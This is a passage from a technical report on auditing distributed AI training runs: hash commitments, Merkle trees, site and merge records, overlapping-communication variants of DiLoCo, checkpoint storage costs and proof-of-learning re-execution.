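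A plain hash doesn't hide content that is easy to guess. If C published the hash of its learning rate, anybody could hash a few hundred plausible values and see which one matched. A commitment prevents this by mixing a secret random number into the content before hashing. According to *A2-DIDM* (Xie, Gai and colleagues, 2024), a commitment must be "binding", meaning that nobody can later open it to different content, and "hiding", meaning that nobody can learn the content from it before it is opened. The drawback of hiding in a shared run is that the parties can't find overlaps in their data by comparing commitments. If A and B both licensed the same archive, plain hashes of identical documents would match, but commitments with different random numbers would not.

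A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. Suppose site C has four data files, $d_1$ to $d_4$, and $H$ is the hash function. C hashes each file, giving $h_1$ to $h_4$, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes again:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad R = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}).$$

The symbol $\|$ means that one string follows the other. C publishes only the root $R$. To show later that $d_3$ was among the files, C hands over $d_3$, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The auditor computes $h_3$, then $h_{34}$, then the root, and compares the result with $R$. C doesn't have to show the other three files.

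The method scales well because each doubling of the number of files adds only one hash to such a proof. C's 4 trillion tokens make about 1.95 billion sequences of 2,048 tokens, and C can prove that a sequence is among them with 31 hashes, or just under a kilobyte. The sequence's position in the tree can also fix its place in the training order. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) applies the method to labelled sound recordings and hashes each label along with the files, so that changing a single label changes the root. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if the result differs from the recorded root.

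### The training transcript

For Shavit's training transcript, the developer saves the information needed to repeat the run (such as the settings, loss function and random seed), the training batches in order, and checkpoints from along the way, including the optimizer state. Somebody else can then start from one checkpoint, train on the recorded batches and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

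At first, the developer gives the inspector only hashes of the settings, the data and each checkpoint. The developer may also have to disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints, which can help the inspector decide which stretches of training to examine. The developer then supplies the files for the stretches the inspector chooses to a computing cluster that both sides trust. This cluster has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. It checks the files against the hashes, runs the inspector's tests and reports only whether they passed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar arrangement, in which the data centre's operator gives the entire transcript to a mutually trusted data centre.

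If one company trains a model at one site, its transcript is a single sequence of checkpoints, each following from the one before. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) build such a sequence with one record per training step. Each record contains fingerprints of the data and of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step. The weights and state after one step must match those before the next. Each record also includes a fingerprint of the previous record, which makes it hard to insert or remove a record later without breaking the chain of fingerprints.

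In a shared run, each merge changes a site's weights in a way that can't be explained from that site's transcript alone. Site C, for example, ends round 411 with one set of weights and begins round 412 with another, which depends on what sites A and B did. The consortium therefore needs a record of what each site does during a round and a record of what the coordinator does at the end of it.

### The site record and the merge record

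In the worked example, call the starting weights version 0 and the result of round 412 version 412. Site C's record for that round would look like this:

| Field | Entry | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Base version | Hash of version 411 | Shows which weights C says it started from |
| Data | Merkle root of the batches, in order | Fixes what C says it trained on |
| Code and settings | Hash of the software and its configuration | A different learning rate gives a different update |
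| Random seeds | Seeds for every random choice | Without them, nobody can repeat the round |
| Hardware | Chip type, number of chips, division of the work | Different chips round numbers differently |
| Steps and tokens | 500 steps, 4.0 billion tokens | Feeds the computation estimate |
| Local state | Hashes of the optimizer state at the start and end | Connects C's rounds with one another |
| Resulting update | Hash of the site update | Connects the round to the merge |

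If a site holds back part of its update for the next round, as Covenant-72B's contributors did, its local state must include the part it held back. Waiting steps need additional fields, which the next section covers.

C signs the record with a private digital key so everyone can tell who made it. Without a signature, one party could copy another's record and claim the work. *Binary Linear Tree Commitment-based Ownership Protection for Distributed Machine Learning* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2024) guards against this by tying each worker's proofs about its weights to that worker's identity key.

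The coordinator's merge record covers the other half of the round:

| Field | Entry for round 412 |
|---|---|
| Previous version | Hash of version 411 |
| Updates received | Hashes of the signed records from A, B and C, with arrival times; any rejected update, with the reason |
| Weight given to each | 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Optimizer state of the merge | Momentum factor and step size; hashes of the momentum $v$ before and after |
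| Resulting version | Hash of version 412 |

A merge is far easier to check than a site's training because it is only a weighted sum with momentum. An auditor who has the three updates, version 411 and the old momentum can compute version 412 on modest hardware if the record also fixes the order of addition and the number format. The auditor could check all 1,000 merges this way, whereas repeating all the local steps would take as much computation as the original run.

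### How the records connect

The 3,000 site records and 1,000 merge records form a graph. For example, version 411 leads to three site records, which lead to one merge record, which leads to version 412. An auditor can start from the hash of the final model and follow the links back to version 0.

Faults show up as missing or inconsistent links between records. If the merge record for round 412 lists an update that matches no signed site record, either someone lost a record or an unlisted site contributed. If C's record gives version 409 as its base, C trained from an outdated version, and the coordinator should have noticed. In George and colleagues' framework, the server rejects a message that refers to the wrong round or the wrong current model. If C signs two different records for the same round, one for the coordinator and one for the auditor, anyone who sees both can use C's signatures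 to prove the contradiction.

Hashes of the local state allow a further check. If C carries its optimizer state over between rounds, the hash at the start of round 412 should match the one at the end of round 411. A mismatch may only mean that C restarted after a crash, but it could also mean that C trained on something between the rounds. This check doesn't work for a site that resets its optimizer each round.

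The coordinator can also leave out an update. George and colleagues can prove that a server correctly combined the updates in its record, but not that it recorded every update it received. They suggest a public append-only log, which lets people add entries but not remove them. If the sites enter their own records there before the merge, an ignored update appears as a site record missing from every merge record.

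The last link connects the final version to the model that customers use. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, propose giving a hash of the verified weights to the company that will host the model. The host hashes the file it receives and refuses to run it if the two hashes differ. Developers often convert weights to another format or a lower precision before release, which changes the hash even if nobody has tampered with the weights, so the conversion needs its own record with a hash of the file before and after.

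### Who keeps the record

The simplest arrangement is for the coordinator to keep all the records, since it already receives the updates and usually has the reporting duty in the EU. But then the party that performs the merges also controls the evidence about them. A neutral registry avoids this, though the parties would have to agree on one, and the government of the country hosting it could demand access or shut it down.

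If a record takes up 2 kilobytes, all 4,000 come to 8 megabytes, so every party can keep a complete copy and a registry can hold another. Only the large files need to be kept in one place. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, divides storage the same way. The trainer publishes Merkle roots on a blockchain, a log that many computers maintain jointly, and keeps the weights and optimizer states itself. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a similar practice in a project that further trained DeepSeek-V4 models. Each stage, including format conversion, saves a description next to its output and a copy of that description in a central registry, so the information is still accessible if the registry is unavailable.

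This arrangement leaves C in charge of its own checkpoints, and a hash is of little use once the hashed file is gone. The contract should therefore specify how long each party must keep its files, and the auditor should count a missing file as a failed check.

### Times, arrivals and corrections

A hash contains no date, and a site's operator can set its clock to any time. C can prove that its record existed by a certain time by sending it to a registry or blockchain that logs when it arrives. To prove that the record isn't much older, C has to include something that nobody could have known earlier, such as the hash of the base version. C can't have completed its record for round 412 before version 411 existed, and the registry received it before the coordinator published version 412, so the record was completed within a window of about 2 hours and 24 minutes. Shavit suggests that the chips'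 built-in software could also log the hash of the advance commitment, which would prove that the developer made the commitment before the chip's later snapshots of the weights.

Suppose C joins on day 50, as in the earlier example, and takes part from round 501. Its first entry should identify the legal entity behind the signing key, since the key can pass to someone else. The entry should also contain C's data commitment (George and colleagues suggest registering datasets when a participant joins), the version C starts from and the state of its optimizer, which is probably empty. The merge weights also change at round 501, from 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B to 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C.

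Leaving is harder to handle because a party that has left has less reason to cooperate. If C had taken part from the beginning and left after round 700, it would hold 700 rounds of checkpoints that an auditor might want. Its last entry should record who will keep them and for how long. If C is closing down, it may have to deposit them with someone else before the others release it from the contract.

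Some of the 4,000 records will contain mistakes, and the parties need a way to correct them without altering the originals. Nguyen and colleagues' ledger keeps every specification a researcher submitted, including the rejected ones. A consortium can likewise leave the faulty record in place and add a signed correction that refers to it. For example, C might discover in round 600 that it made only 480 steps in round 412 because a machine failed. The correction would reduce the token count from 4.0 to 3.84 billion. An auditor should be more suspicious of corrections that arrive after the parties know which rounds will be examined.

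A party can disclose some errors but not repair them. If C trained on the wrong files in round 412, it can correct its description of the data, but version 412 and the 588 versions after it are already affected by those files.

### What storage costs

The large files are mostly checkpoints. For the worked example's 100 billion parameters, the weights and optimizer state take up 1.2 terabytes, as calculated earlier. Many training systems also keep a copy of the weights at two bytes per number for faster arithmetic, which brings a full checkpoint to 1.4 terabytes. If each of the three sites saves one per round, the total is

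$$3 \times 1{,}000 \times 1.4\ \text{TB} = 4.2\ \text{PB},$$

where a petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes. At a single site, saving at the same interval would take 1.4 PB. C does only a fifth of the work but has to store a third of the files, because the size of a checkpoint depends on the model and not on the site's share of the training.

Saving a checkpoint every 50 steps instead of every 500 raises total storage to 42 PB. But an auditor can then check a stretch of training by repeating only 50 steps, which takes a tenth of the compute.

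The parties' ability to afford this depends on how long they keep the files. If an hour on an H100 chip costs \$2, the run takes about 8.4 million chip-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed and costs about \$17 million. If storage costs \$20 per terabyte a month, keeping 4.2 PB for a year adds about \$1 million, or 6 per cent of the cost of the run, and keeping 42 PB adds \$10 million, or 60 per cent. Shavit points out that developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent. At these assumed prices, a checkpoint per round is tolerable, but one every 50 steps is tolerable only if the parties can delete most of them.

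Nguyen and colleagues describe a way to store fewer checkpoints. After each pass through the data, the trainer publishes a single Merkle root for all the checkpoints from that pass. An unpredictable random draw then selects which segments to check, and the trainer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17, although the largest models tested had only 500,000 parameters. Large language models may see most of their data only once, so the consortium would make the draw after each round instead. If each site kept one of the ten 50-step segments, with a full checkpoint at the start and only the weights at the end, it would store 1.8 TB per round. The total would be 5.4 PB instead of 42 PB.

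The drawback is that deletion is permanent, so if an auditor becomes suspicious of round 412 two years later, nine-tenths of it can no longer be checked. The draws must also not run out early, because a site that knows the last draw has taken place can do as it likes afterwards.

Liu and Sharma avoid most of the storage by repeating a small random share of the steps during training. For a model of 2 billion parameters on two chips, training took at most 19 per cent longer. Their working version assumes that the trainer can't tamper with a disguised checking program on its own machines. That assumption is hard for an auditor to accept when the machines belong to a party under another government.

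### What a perfect record does not prove

A record can be complete, signed and free of contradictions even if the training never took place. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists four checks for a training ledger: recompute the dataset root, recompute the hash chain, compare the first and last weights with the expected ones, and check whether the recorded test results are consistent. None of these checks reruns any training, so a carefully invented ledger could pass them all.

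Inventing a training history may not be difficult. Xie, Gai and colleagues describe an attacker who has a finished model and moves a set of random weights towards the finished ones in small, even steps, saving a "checkpoint" at each. The checkpoints form a smooth series that ends at the finished model. Hashing these files proves only that nobody changed them afterwards. To find out whether training would lead from one checkpoint to the next, an auditor has to repeat some of the training or obtain a mathematical proof of the computation. Later sections cover both.

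The same limit applies to the data. George and colleagues note that a participant can prove something about the data it committed to without showing that the data is genuine. C could commit to a clean set of texts and train on a different set.

The record also can't rule out additional work. Shavit encourages companies to publish hashed transcripts of their large runs but says this wouldn't prove they hadn't also trained other models in secret. If C trained version 1,000 for another week after the last merge, all 4,000 records would still be consistent with one another.

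## Recording the updates made while waiting for remote partners

In the worked example, an update contains 100 billion numbers at two bytes each, or 200 gigabytes. Over a link of 25 gigabits per second, site C takes 64 seconds to send its update and another 64 seconds to receive the merged model. If C's chips sit idle during both transfers, they lose about a day and a half over 1,000 rounds. At 2 gigabits per second, they would lose more than 18 days.

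Sites also lose time waiting for one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a Google paper, the Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) ran eight groups of chips from two hardware generations. The slowest group was 18 per cent slower than the fastest, even before the team added artificial delays. When every merge waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work only 84 per cent of the time.

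Engineers therefore let each site keep training while its update, or the merged model, is in transit. The local steps it makes during this time are waiting steps. When the merged model arrives, the site has both the weights it has been training and the weights it just received, and published designs combine them in different ways. Knowing that C made 500 steps in round 412 is therefore no longer enough to tell which of those steps affected the shared model.

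### Merging the model in parts

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* splits the model's layers into fragments and merges one fragment at a time across sites. With two fragments, each merged every 100 steps, the sites exchange one at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the other at steps 150, 250 and so on. The link therefore carries less data at a time than if the sites merged the whole model at once every 100 steps.

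Let $\theta_{i,f}^{(s)}$ be site $i$'s weights for fragment $f$ after local step $s$, and $\Theta_f$ the last shared version of that fragment. When the fragment's turn comes, each of the $M$ sites sends its update, and the merge (with momentum, as before) produces a new shared version:

$$\Delta_{i,f} = \Theta_f - \theta_{i,f}^{(s)}, \qquad \Theta_f^{\text{new}} = \text{Merge}\Big(\Theta_f,\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \Delta_{i,f}\Big).$$

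The sites don't stop for this. They make $\tau$ waiting steps and then combine their current weights with the new version, using a mixing factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_{i,f}^{(s+\tau)} \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_{i,f}^{(s+\tau)} + (1-\lambda)\,\Theta_f^{\text{new}}.$$

In the earlier example with a single weight, site A moved the weight from 1.00 to 0.90, and the merge gave 0.942. Suppose A keeps training its own copy while it waits, and the weight reaches 0.88. With $\lambda = 0$, A discards the waiting steps and continues from 0.942. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it continues from 0.911, a value that no other party has in its files.

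The method had little effect on model quality in the published tests, which went up to 4 billion parameters. At 1 billion, the loss on held-out text was 2.48, compared with 2.49 for both ordinary DiLoCo and conventional training. In a smaller model, up to ten waiting steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 per cent, though the paper recommends stopping at five because a longer overlap saves little more time. Training also worked with a different number of waiting steps at each site, so an auditor can't assume that C waited as long as A.

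The fragments seem to matter a great deal. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to use the overlap without them, exchanging a whole 1.5-billion-parameter model during five waiting steps. Training diverged after about 900 steps, or after about 500 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper. The published pseudocode for Streaming DiLoCo was ambiguous in places and there was no public code, so the researchers had to ask the method's inventors for details. An auditor therefore can't tell which update rule a site used from an entry that reads only "Streaming DiLoCo". The record also has to give the division into fragments, their schedule, $\tau$ and $\lambda$.

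### Applying one's own update before the others arrive

*Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (Kale, Douillard and Donchev, 2025) extends the overlap to a whole round. Each site sends its update, starts the next round immediately, and receives the average of the previous round's updates only when the new round ends. Every step after the first round is therefore taken while the site waits for an average.

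In the simplest version, a site returns to the weights it had at the start of the round and applies the average update from the previous round. Its own copy then lacks its latest update until a round later, when that update is included in the next average. This works poorly. In a model with 500 million parameters, the loss was 3.01, compared with 2.67 without overlap.

The better version, called eager updates, uses the fact that a site already has its own newest update. Let $\Delta_i^{(r)}$ be site $i$'s update from round $r$, and $\Delta^{(r-1)}$ the average of all updates from the round before. The site removes its old contribution from that average and puts in the new one:

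$$\tilde{\Delta}_i^{(r)} = \Delta^{(r-1)} + \frac{1}{M}\left(\Delta_i^{(r)} - \Delta_i^{(r-1)}\right).$$

It then feeds $\tilde{\Delta}_i^{(r)}$ to the optimizer for merging. With unequal shares, $1/M$ would presumably become the site's share $p_i$. Suppose the old updates from A, B and C are again 0.10, 0.06 and −0.05, with a weighted average of 0.058, and the new ones are 0.08, 0.05 and −0.02. Then A applies 0.048, B applies 0.055 and C applies 0.064. With no momentum and a step size of one, if all three copies of the weight were at 1.00, they would now be 0.952, 0.945 and 0.936.

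Version 412 therefore exists as three different copies, which need never become identical again. *LACCO* (2026), which proposes an alternative, notes that the copies can drift apart for this reason. Kale and colleagues considered averaging them periodically but found no benefit. This is a large change for an auditor because each site now performs its own merge with its own momentum. The run has 3,000 merge records instead of 1,000, and somebody has to record how the parties made the released model from the three copies.

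An auditor also needs to check the subtraction in the formula. If C did not subtract $\Delta_C^{(r-1)}$, its own copy of the model would count each of its updates twice, once when C makes it and again as part of the average. An auditor could detect this by recomputing C's merge, which requires C's two latest updates and the average it received.

Kale and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on two sites. With 250 billion tokens, eager updates gave a loss of 2.46, compared with 2.45 for conventional training. They also simulated a model of 100 billion parameters and found that eager updates would need a link of 0.4 gigabits per second, compared with 471.5 for conventional training. A consortium with poor connections might well choose eager updates for this reason, but these tests don't establish that the method maintains model quality with many sites or at 100 billion parameters.

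### Merging once enough sites have reported

In Decoupled DiLoCo, the coordinator doesn't wait for everyone. It needs reports from a minimum number of sites, the quorum, and then allows a short grace period in which others can still join. It leaves out the rest for that merge. Each site reports two counters for every fragment, the tokens $c_i^{\text{tok}}$ and the steps $c_i^{\text{step}}$ since it last received that fragment. These determine how much its update counts:

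$$w_i = c_i^{\text{tok}} \times \frac{c_i^{\text{tok}}}{c_i^{\text{step}}}, \qquad \Delta_f = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} w_i\,(\Theta_f - \theta_{i,f})}{\sum_{i \in R} w_i}, \qquad \Theta_f^{\text{new}} = \text{Merge}(\Theta_f, \Delta_f),$$

where $R$ is the set of sites that reported in time. Each site then overwrites its copy of the fragment with $\Theta_f^{\text{new}}$ and resets the two counters to zero. This is the rule with $\lambda = 0$, which the team found best with more than a few sites.

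The formula above uses plain averaging, but for most of the weights the team averaged the lengths and directions of the updates separately. The updates point in nearly unrelated directions, so a plain average comes out too short. An auditor who recomputed those merges as weighted sums would get the wrong result.

The weighting gives larger shares to sites that process many tokens in few steps. In the worked example, it would change the shares from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The token count enters the formula twice, so if C reported double its true number, its weight would quadruple and its share would rise from 0.11 to 0.32. Google didn't need to worry about this because it ran all the sites itself. In a consortium, a party can gain influence over the model by misreporting a counter, so an auditor should check the counters against the committed data.

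The counters don't record all the training either. In the main experiments, the team used 24 fragments, merged each one every 24 steps and allowed two waiting steps. A site therefore overwrites two of every 24 steps on each fragment, and the counter covers only the other 22. Adding up the counters would miss about 8 per cent of the tokens. Since only two fragments are in transit at any time, the site keeps each step's update in about eleven-twelfths of the model and overwrites it in the rest. A record of such a run therefore has to show, separately for each fragment, whether each step was kept or overwritten.

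In its largest demonstration, Google trained a model of 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips spread over four regions of the United States. Douillard (2026) says in the company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, that the links ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In its paper, the team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because nobody had reserved the bandwidth that a serious conventional run would have had.

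The evidence on quality comes mainly from other models. At 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 per cent on text benchmarks and 55.3 on image benchmarks, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for conventional training. Douillard also reports that, under frequent simulated failures, its chips did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for conventional training. The paper's fairer comparison, a conventional system that can continue on fewer chips after a failure, reached 58 per cent.

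The 12-billion-parameter run is good evidence that the method works over ordinary long-distance links. But one company in one country ran all of it on its own software, so the run hardly tests whether separate parties would keep compatible logs.

### Updates that arrive after the model has moved on

All these designs try to limit how old an update can get. In a fully asynchronous run, however, the coordinator merges each update as it arrives, even if the shared model has changed several times since the site started working on it. *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling* (Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues, 2024) studied this with models of up to 150 million parameters. Plain asynchronous merging did clearly worse per update than waiting for all sites, and momentum seemed to be the main difficulty.

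Suppose C trains from version 403 while A and B carry on, and C's update reaches the coordinator when the shared model is at version 411. The update is then eight versions old. Liu and colleagues tested multiplying an update of age $a$ by $(1+a)^{-1/2}$, which would cut C's update to a third of its size. They also tested a variant that drops updates older than ten versions. Neither helped much, and they got better results by applying the momentum less often and giving slower machines fewer local steps.

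Shah and Sun (2026), in *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*, use a steeper discount, which with their default settings is

$$\sigma(a) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi a}{32}\right)e^{-0.2a}$$

up to an age of 32 and zero beyond it. C's update would then enter the merge at 17 per cent of its size. The standard optimizer applies no discount at all. In their tests with 1 billion parameters, it reached a loss of 241 at an age of eight, when random guessing gives about 10.8. Their own method reached 9.94, which is stable but barely better than guessing. The runs were very short, and the delays were longer than in normal use, so the tests show that age can matter enormously without showing that old updates are much use.

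The discount may also vary within a single update. The method in *HeLoCo* (2026) compares each block of an old update with the direction in which the shared model is already moving, and keeps, shrinks or turns the block accordingly. The coordinator then merges the corrected update, not the one the site sent. A merge record for such a run needs both the update as it arrived and the correction, because otherwise the recorded updates won't add up to the change in the shared model.

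An outdated base version is normal in an asynchronous run, although an earlier section treated it as a fault that the coordinator should have noticed. Here, a base version is at fault only if it is older than the agreed limit or somebody recorded it incorrectly.

### Four fates of a waiting step

Depending on the design, a site or the coordinator does one of four things with the work of a waiting step.

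| Fate | Where it occurs | What the record must contain | What goes wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept and merged later | Eager updates; fragments not in transit | Which later update contains the step; for eager updates, the site's previous update too | The auditor counts the step twice or not at all |
| Blended with the incoming model | Streaming DiLoCo with $\lambda$ above 0 | The mixing factor; the site's weights just before and just after the arrival | Nobody can establish the weights from which the site continued |
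| Overwritten | Decoupled DiLoCo; Streaming DiLoCo with $\lambda = 0$ | The data used; the weights and optimizer state after the arrival | A site can claim to have discarded training that it kept |
| Merged late | Asynchronous runs | The true base version; the age; any discount or correction | The auditor repeats the round from the wrong weights and accuses an honest site, or misses a dishonest one |

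For all four, the site record also needs to include the local step at which the site sent its update and the step at which it received the merged model. C's entry for round 412 might show that C sent its previous update after step 205,500 and loaded version 411 after step 205,507.

Overwriting is the easiest outcome to confirm. If C replaced its weights with version 411, the hash of its weights after step 205,507 will match the hash of version 411, provided both are in the same number format. Blended weights won't match anything published, so an auditor has to obtain C's weights from just before version 411 arrived, or regenerate them by repeating the seven waiting steps, and then repeat the blending.

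But overwriting the weights doesn't remove all the effects of the training. The published algorithm for Decoupled DiLoCo resets the weights and the counters but not the optimizer state, which includes AdamW's average of past gradients. Suppose this average keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each step, as in Shah and Sun's local training. Just after the arrival, a little over half of the average comes from the seven waiting steps, and the site applies that part to the new weights over the next few dozen steps. If we ignore AdamW's scaling by squared gradients, about two-thirds of those seven batches' total effect on the weights comes after the overwriting, which therefore doesn't remove it. An auditor who wants to exclude any influence from the overwritten data has to verify that the site also restored or reset its optimizer state.

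### Why the order of arrival matters

Repeating an asynchronous round, unlike a synchronous one, requires the right order as well as the right updates, because momentum gives an early update a different effect from a late one. For example, a coordinator uses the usual DiLoCo settings, a momentum factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.7, and starts with no momentum and a shared weight of 1.00. It receives updates of 0.10 from A and −0.05 from C. The weight ends at 0.877 if the coordinator merges A's update first and at 0.962 if it merges C's first. The order also changes every later update, because the sites train from the resulting weight.

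Liu and colleagues found that merging updates one after another did noticeably worse than averaging them first, even when all the workers had equally fast machines and their updates arrived together.

An auditor can sometimes work out the order in which the coordinator merged the updates by trying each possible order and checking the hash of the result. Three updates have six possible orders, and only one is likely to reproduce the recorded hash. With 17 updates, about the number merged in an average Covenant-72B round, the auditor would have about $3.6 \times 10^{14}$ orders to try. Even after finding the right order, the auditor still wouldn't know at which local step each site loaded the merged version.

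The Decoupled DiLoCo Team solves this with an "event tape". At every local step, each worker logs its token counters, failures and recoveries, together with a vector clock, which is a list of the worker's own step number and the latest step number it has received for each of the others. The vector clock works even if the machines' clocks are wrong. To repeat the run, the software follows the tape so that every merge includes the same sites and updates arrive at the same steps. The team says the result is identical down to the last bit. Sites with different chips may still round differently, which the next section addresses.

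At 100 bytes per step, the tape for the worked example's 1.5 million local steps would take up 150 megabytes, compared with petabytes for the checkpoints. Making the tape trustworthy is harder than storing it. Vector clocks can expose a coordinator that claims to have merged an update before the site had made it, but they can't establish which of two independent updates arrived first. Unless an outside registry timestamps arrivals, the auditor has only the coordinator's log as evidence of that order.

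A repeat also needs checkpoints that are consistent with each other. Suppose C saves its state just after sending an update, and the coordinator saves its state just before receiving that update. Then the update is in neither checkpoint, and a run restarted from them would lose it. Google's system avoids this by passing a marker along with the ordinary messages. Each site saves its state when the marker reaches it, and the coordinator also saves any update still in transit.

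The log should also record recoveries from crashes. A site that has been offline for a long time copies the weights and optimizer state of a healthy site and catches up from there. If C copied A's state, C's chain of local-state hashes would break. The log should name A as the source and give the step, so that an auditor can match C's new state with A's instead of suspecting that C trained between rounds. The parties may not like this procedure because it gives one party's optimizer state to another.

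### How much training the waiting steps contain

If the sites in the worked example never pause, a round of 8,640 seconds with 500 steps gives 17.3 seconds a step. A wait of 128 seconds then covers about seven steps. Over 1,000 rounds, at 40 million tokens a step for the three sites together, this makes

$$7 \times 1{,}000 \times 4\times10^{7} = 2.8\times10^{11}\ \text{tokens}, \qquad 6\times10^{11} \times 2.8\times10^{11} \approx 1.7\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

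| | Site A | Site B | Site C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 10 trillion | 6 trillion | 4 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Tokens in waiting steps | 140 billion | 84 billion | 56 billion | 280 billion |
| FLOP in waiting steps | $8.4\times10^{22}$ | $5.0\times10^{22}$ | $3.4\times10^{22}$ | $1.7\times10^{23}$ |

The overwritten steps account for 1.4 per cent of the run's computation. That is far inside the 30 per cent margin that the European Commission accepts, so it will rarely matter whether the law counts these steps.

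However, the percentage depends heavily on the link and the chips. At 5 gigabits per second, the upper end of Google's range, the wait would cover 37 steps and 7.4 per cent of the run. At 2 gigabits per second, it would cover about 93 steps and 18.5 per cent. If each step took 4.9 seconds, as Kale and colleagues assume for a model of this size, 128 seconds would cover 26 steps. The example also exchanges the whole model at once, as in the run that diverged in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*. A real consortium would more likely exchange it in fragments. With 24 fragments, each round trip would take only about five seconds, and a single waiting step would be enough.

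The 280 billion tokens are a lot of content, about twice what Google used to train the 9-billion-parameter model. C's part alone is more than twice the 26 billion tokens used to train the smallest models in the same paper. The computation is also large, since $1.7\times10^{23}$ FLOP would be enough on its own to take a new model past the EU's lower threshold.

What a model learns from a text depends on its content, so an auditor who has to rule out a certain kind of data can't ignore 56 billion tokens just because they are 1.4 per cent of a site's work. If the parties agree that waiting steps "don't count", they may also stop recording the data used in them, and a party could then hide data there. The site record should therefore commit to the batches of waiting steps as it does for all other steps, including those the site expects to overwrite. The next section discusses how many of these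 steps an auditor should repeat.

### Reconciling steps, tokens and updates

For each site, an auditor can check that the numbers add up in the following order.

1. Count the local steps in the site's log. The step numbers should run without gaps or repeats, apart from recorded crashes.
2. Give every step, or every step and fragment, one of the four fates. Two more entries cover work that never reached the model: steps in updates that the coordinator rejected and steps in updates that were still in transit when training ended. Together, these should equal the steps in the log.
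3. Do the same for tokens, using the batches in the Merkle tree. The total should match the site's data record and its report on computation.
4. Match every update that left the site with one entry at the coordinator, either as merged or as rejected. For each merged update, check that the site had already loaded the stated base version when it started the work.
5. Recalculate the merge weights from the step and token counts, and compare them with the weights the coordinator used.

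If the sites overwrite their waiting steps, C's log should contain 500,000 steps, with 6,993 recorded as overwritten (seven for each of the 999 waits between the 1,000 rounds) and 493,007 as merged. At 8 million tokens a step, about 56 billion tokens are overwritten and 3.944 trillion merged, which add up to C's 4 trillion. If C reports that its updates include all 500,000 steps, it either counted the overwritten steps by mistake or didn't overwrite them. A verifier could tell which from the hashes of C's weights after each arrival.

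With eager updates, the parties record no update as overwritten. But when training stops, each site has applied its own last update and not those of the others. Unless the parties do a final merge, A's copy lacks C's last 500 steps, and whether the released model includes them depends on whose copy the parties release.

An auditor needs little more than steps 1 and 3 for a single site with an exchange at every training step. Each training step there leads directly to the next, and the number of training steps times the batch size gives the token count. Some work is lost, for example when the site crashes and repeats the training steps since its last checkpoint, but this happens only occasionally and is recorded in one log. By contrast, the three sites in the worked example have to account for 2,997 waits, and a mistake about any of them can make an honest record look false.

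## Repeating parts of the training to test the record

An auditor can check whether a recorded stretch of training took place by repeating it from the training transcript, which is called re-execution. In a shared run, this covers both local training and merging, which take very different amounts of compute. Repeating site C's 500 local steps from one round takes $2.4\times10^{21}$ FLOP, or about 1,700 hours on an H100, and requires C's data. Recomputing the merge at the end of that round takes roughly $10^{12}$ operations and requires only the updates and the coordinator's own state. An auditor can therefore check every merge but only a sample of the local training.

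### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned re-execution into a formal test. The developer keeps a log much like a training transcript, encrypts it so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it. The verifier picks a stretch of $k$ steps, repeats it, and accepts the record if

$$d(W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k}) \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $W_{t+k}$ stands for the recorded weights, $W'_{t+k}$ for the repeated ones, $d$ for a measure of distance and $\varepsilon$ for the tolerance. (The symbol $\varepsilon$ follows the restatement in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023).)

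The test needs a tolerance because a repeat rarely ends at exactly the same weights. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 78,000 steps and repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and batches. The second model ended up 95.5 per cent as far from the first as an unrelated model. When they restarted from the recorded weights at every step, the figure was 0.1 per cent. Small differences build up, so the verifier has to return to a recorded checkpoint often enough to keep the error in an honest repeat well below the distance between unrelated models. A checkpoint every 390 steps was enough for ResNet-20. This is encouraging for rounds of 500 steps, although a result from a small image classifier is weak evidence about a language model with 100 billion parameters.

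Jia and colleagues also considered shared training, where the model's owner checks workers it doesn't trust. In the worked example, the coordinator or an auditor would take the owner's place. If a run starts from an existing model, Jia and colleagues require a proof for that model too, and for any earlier model it was built from. If the developer claims a random start, a statistical test checks whether the starting weights look random. ResNet-20's weights failed this test after about seven training steps, and the larger ResNet-50's after one.

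To save computation, their verifier repeats only the stretches of training in which the weights changed most. In a shared run, a site's weights also jump whenever it loads a merged model, so the auditor should measure the change within a round, excluding the jump from the merge.

### Defences against forged records

Forged records have since passed early checks that relied on a tolerance. In response, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a stricter protocol called proof-of-training-data. Proof-of-learning was meant to make forging a record take at least as much computation as honest training, while the newer protocol is meant to hold even if the forger uses more.

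Its main defence takes away the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. Both come from a random seed, which the developer has to compute from the data itself:

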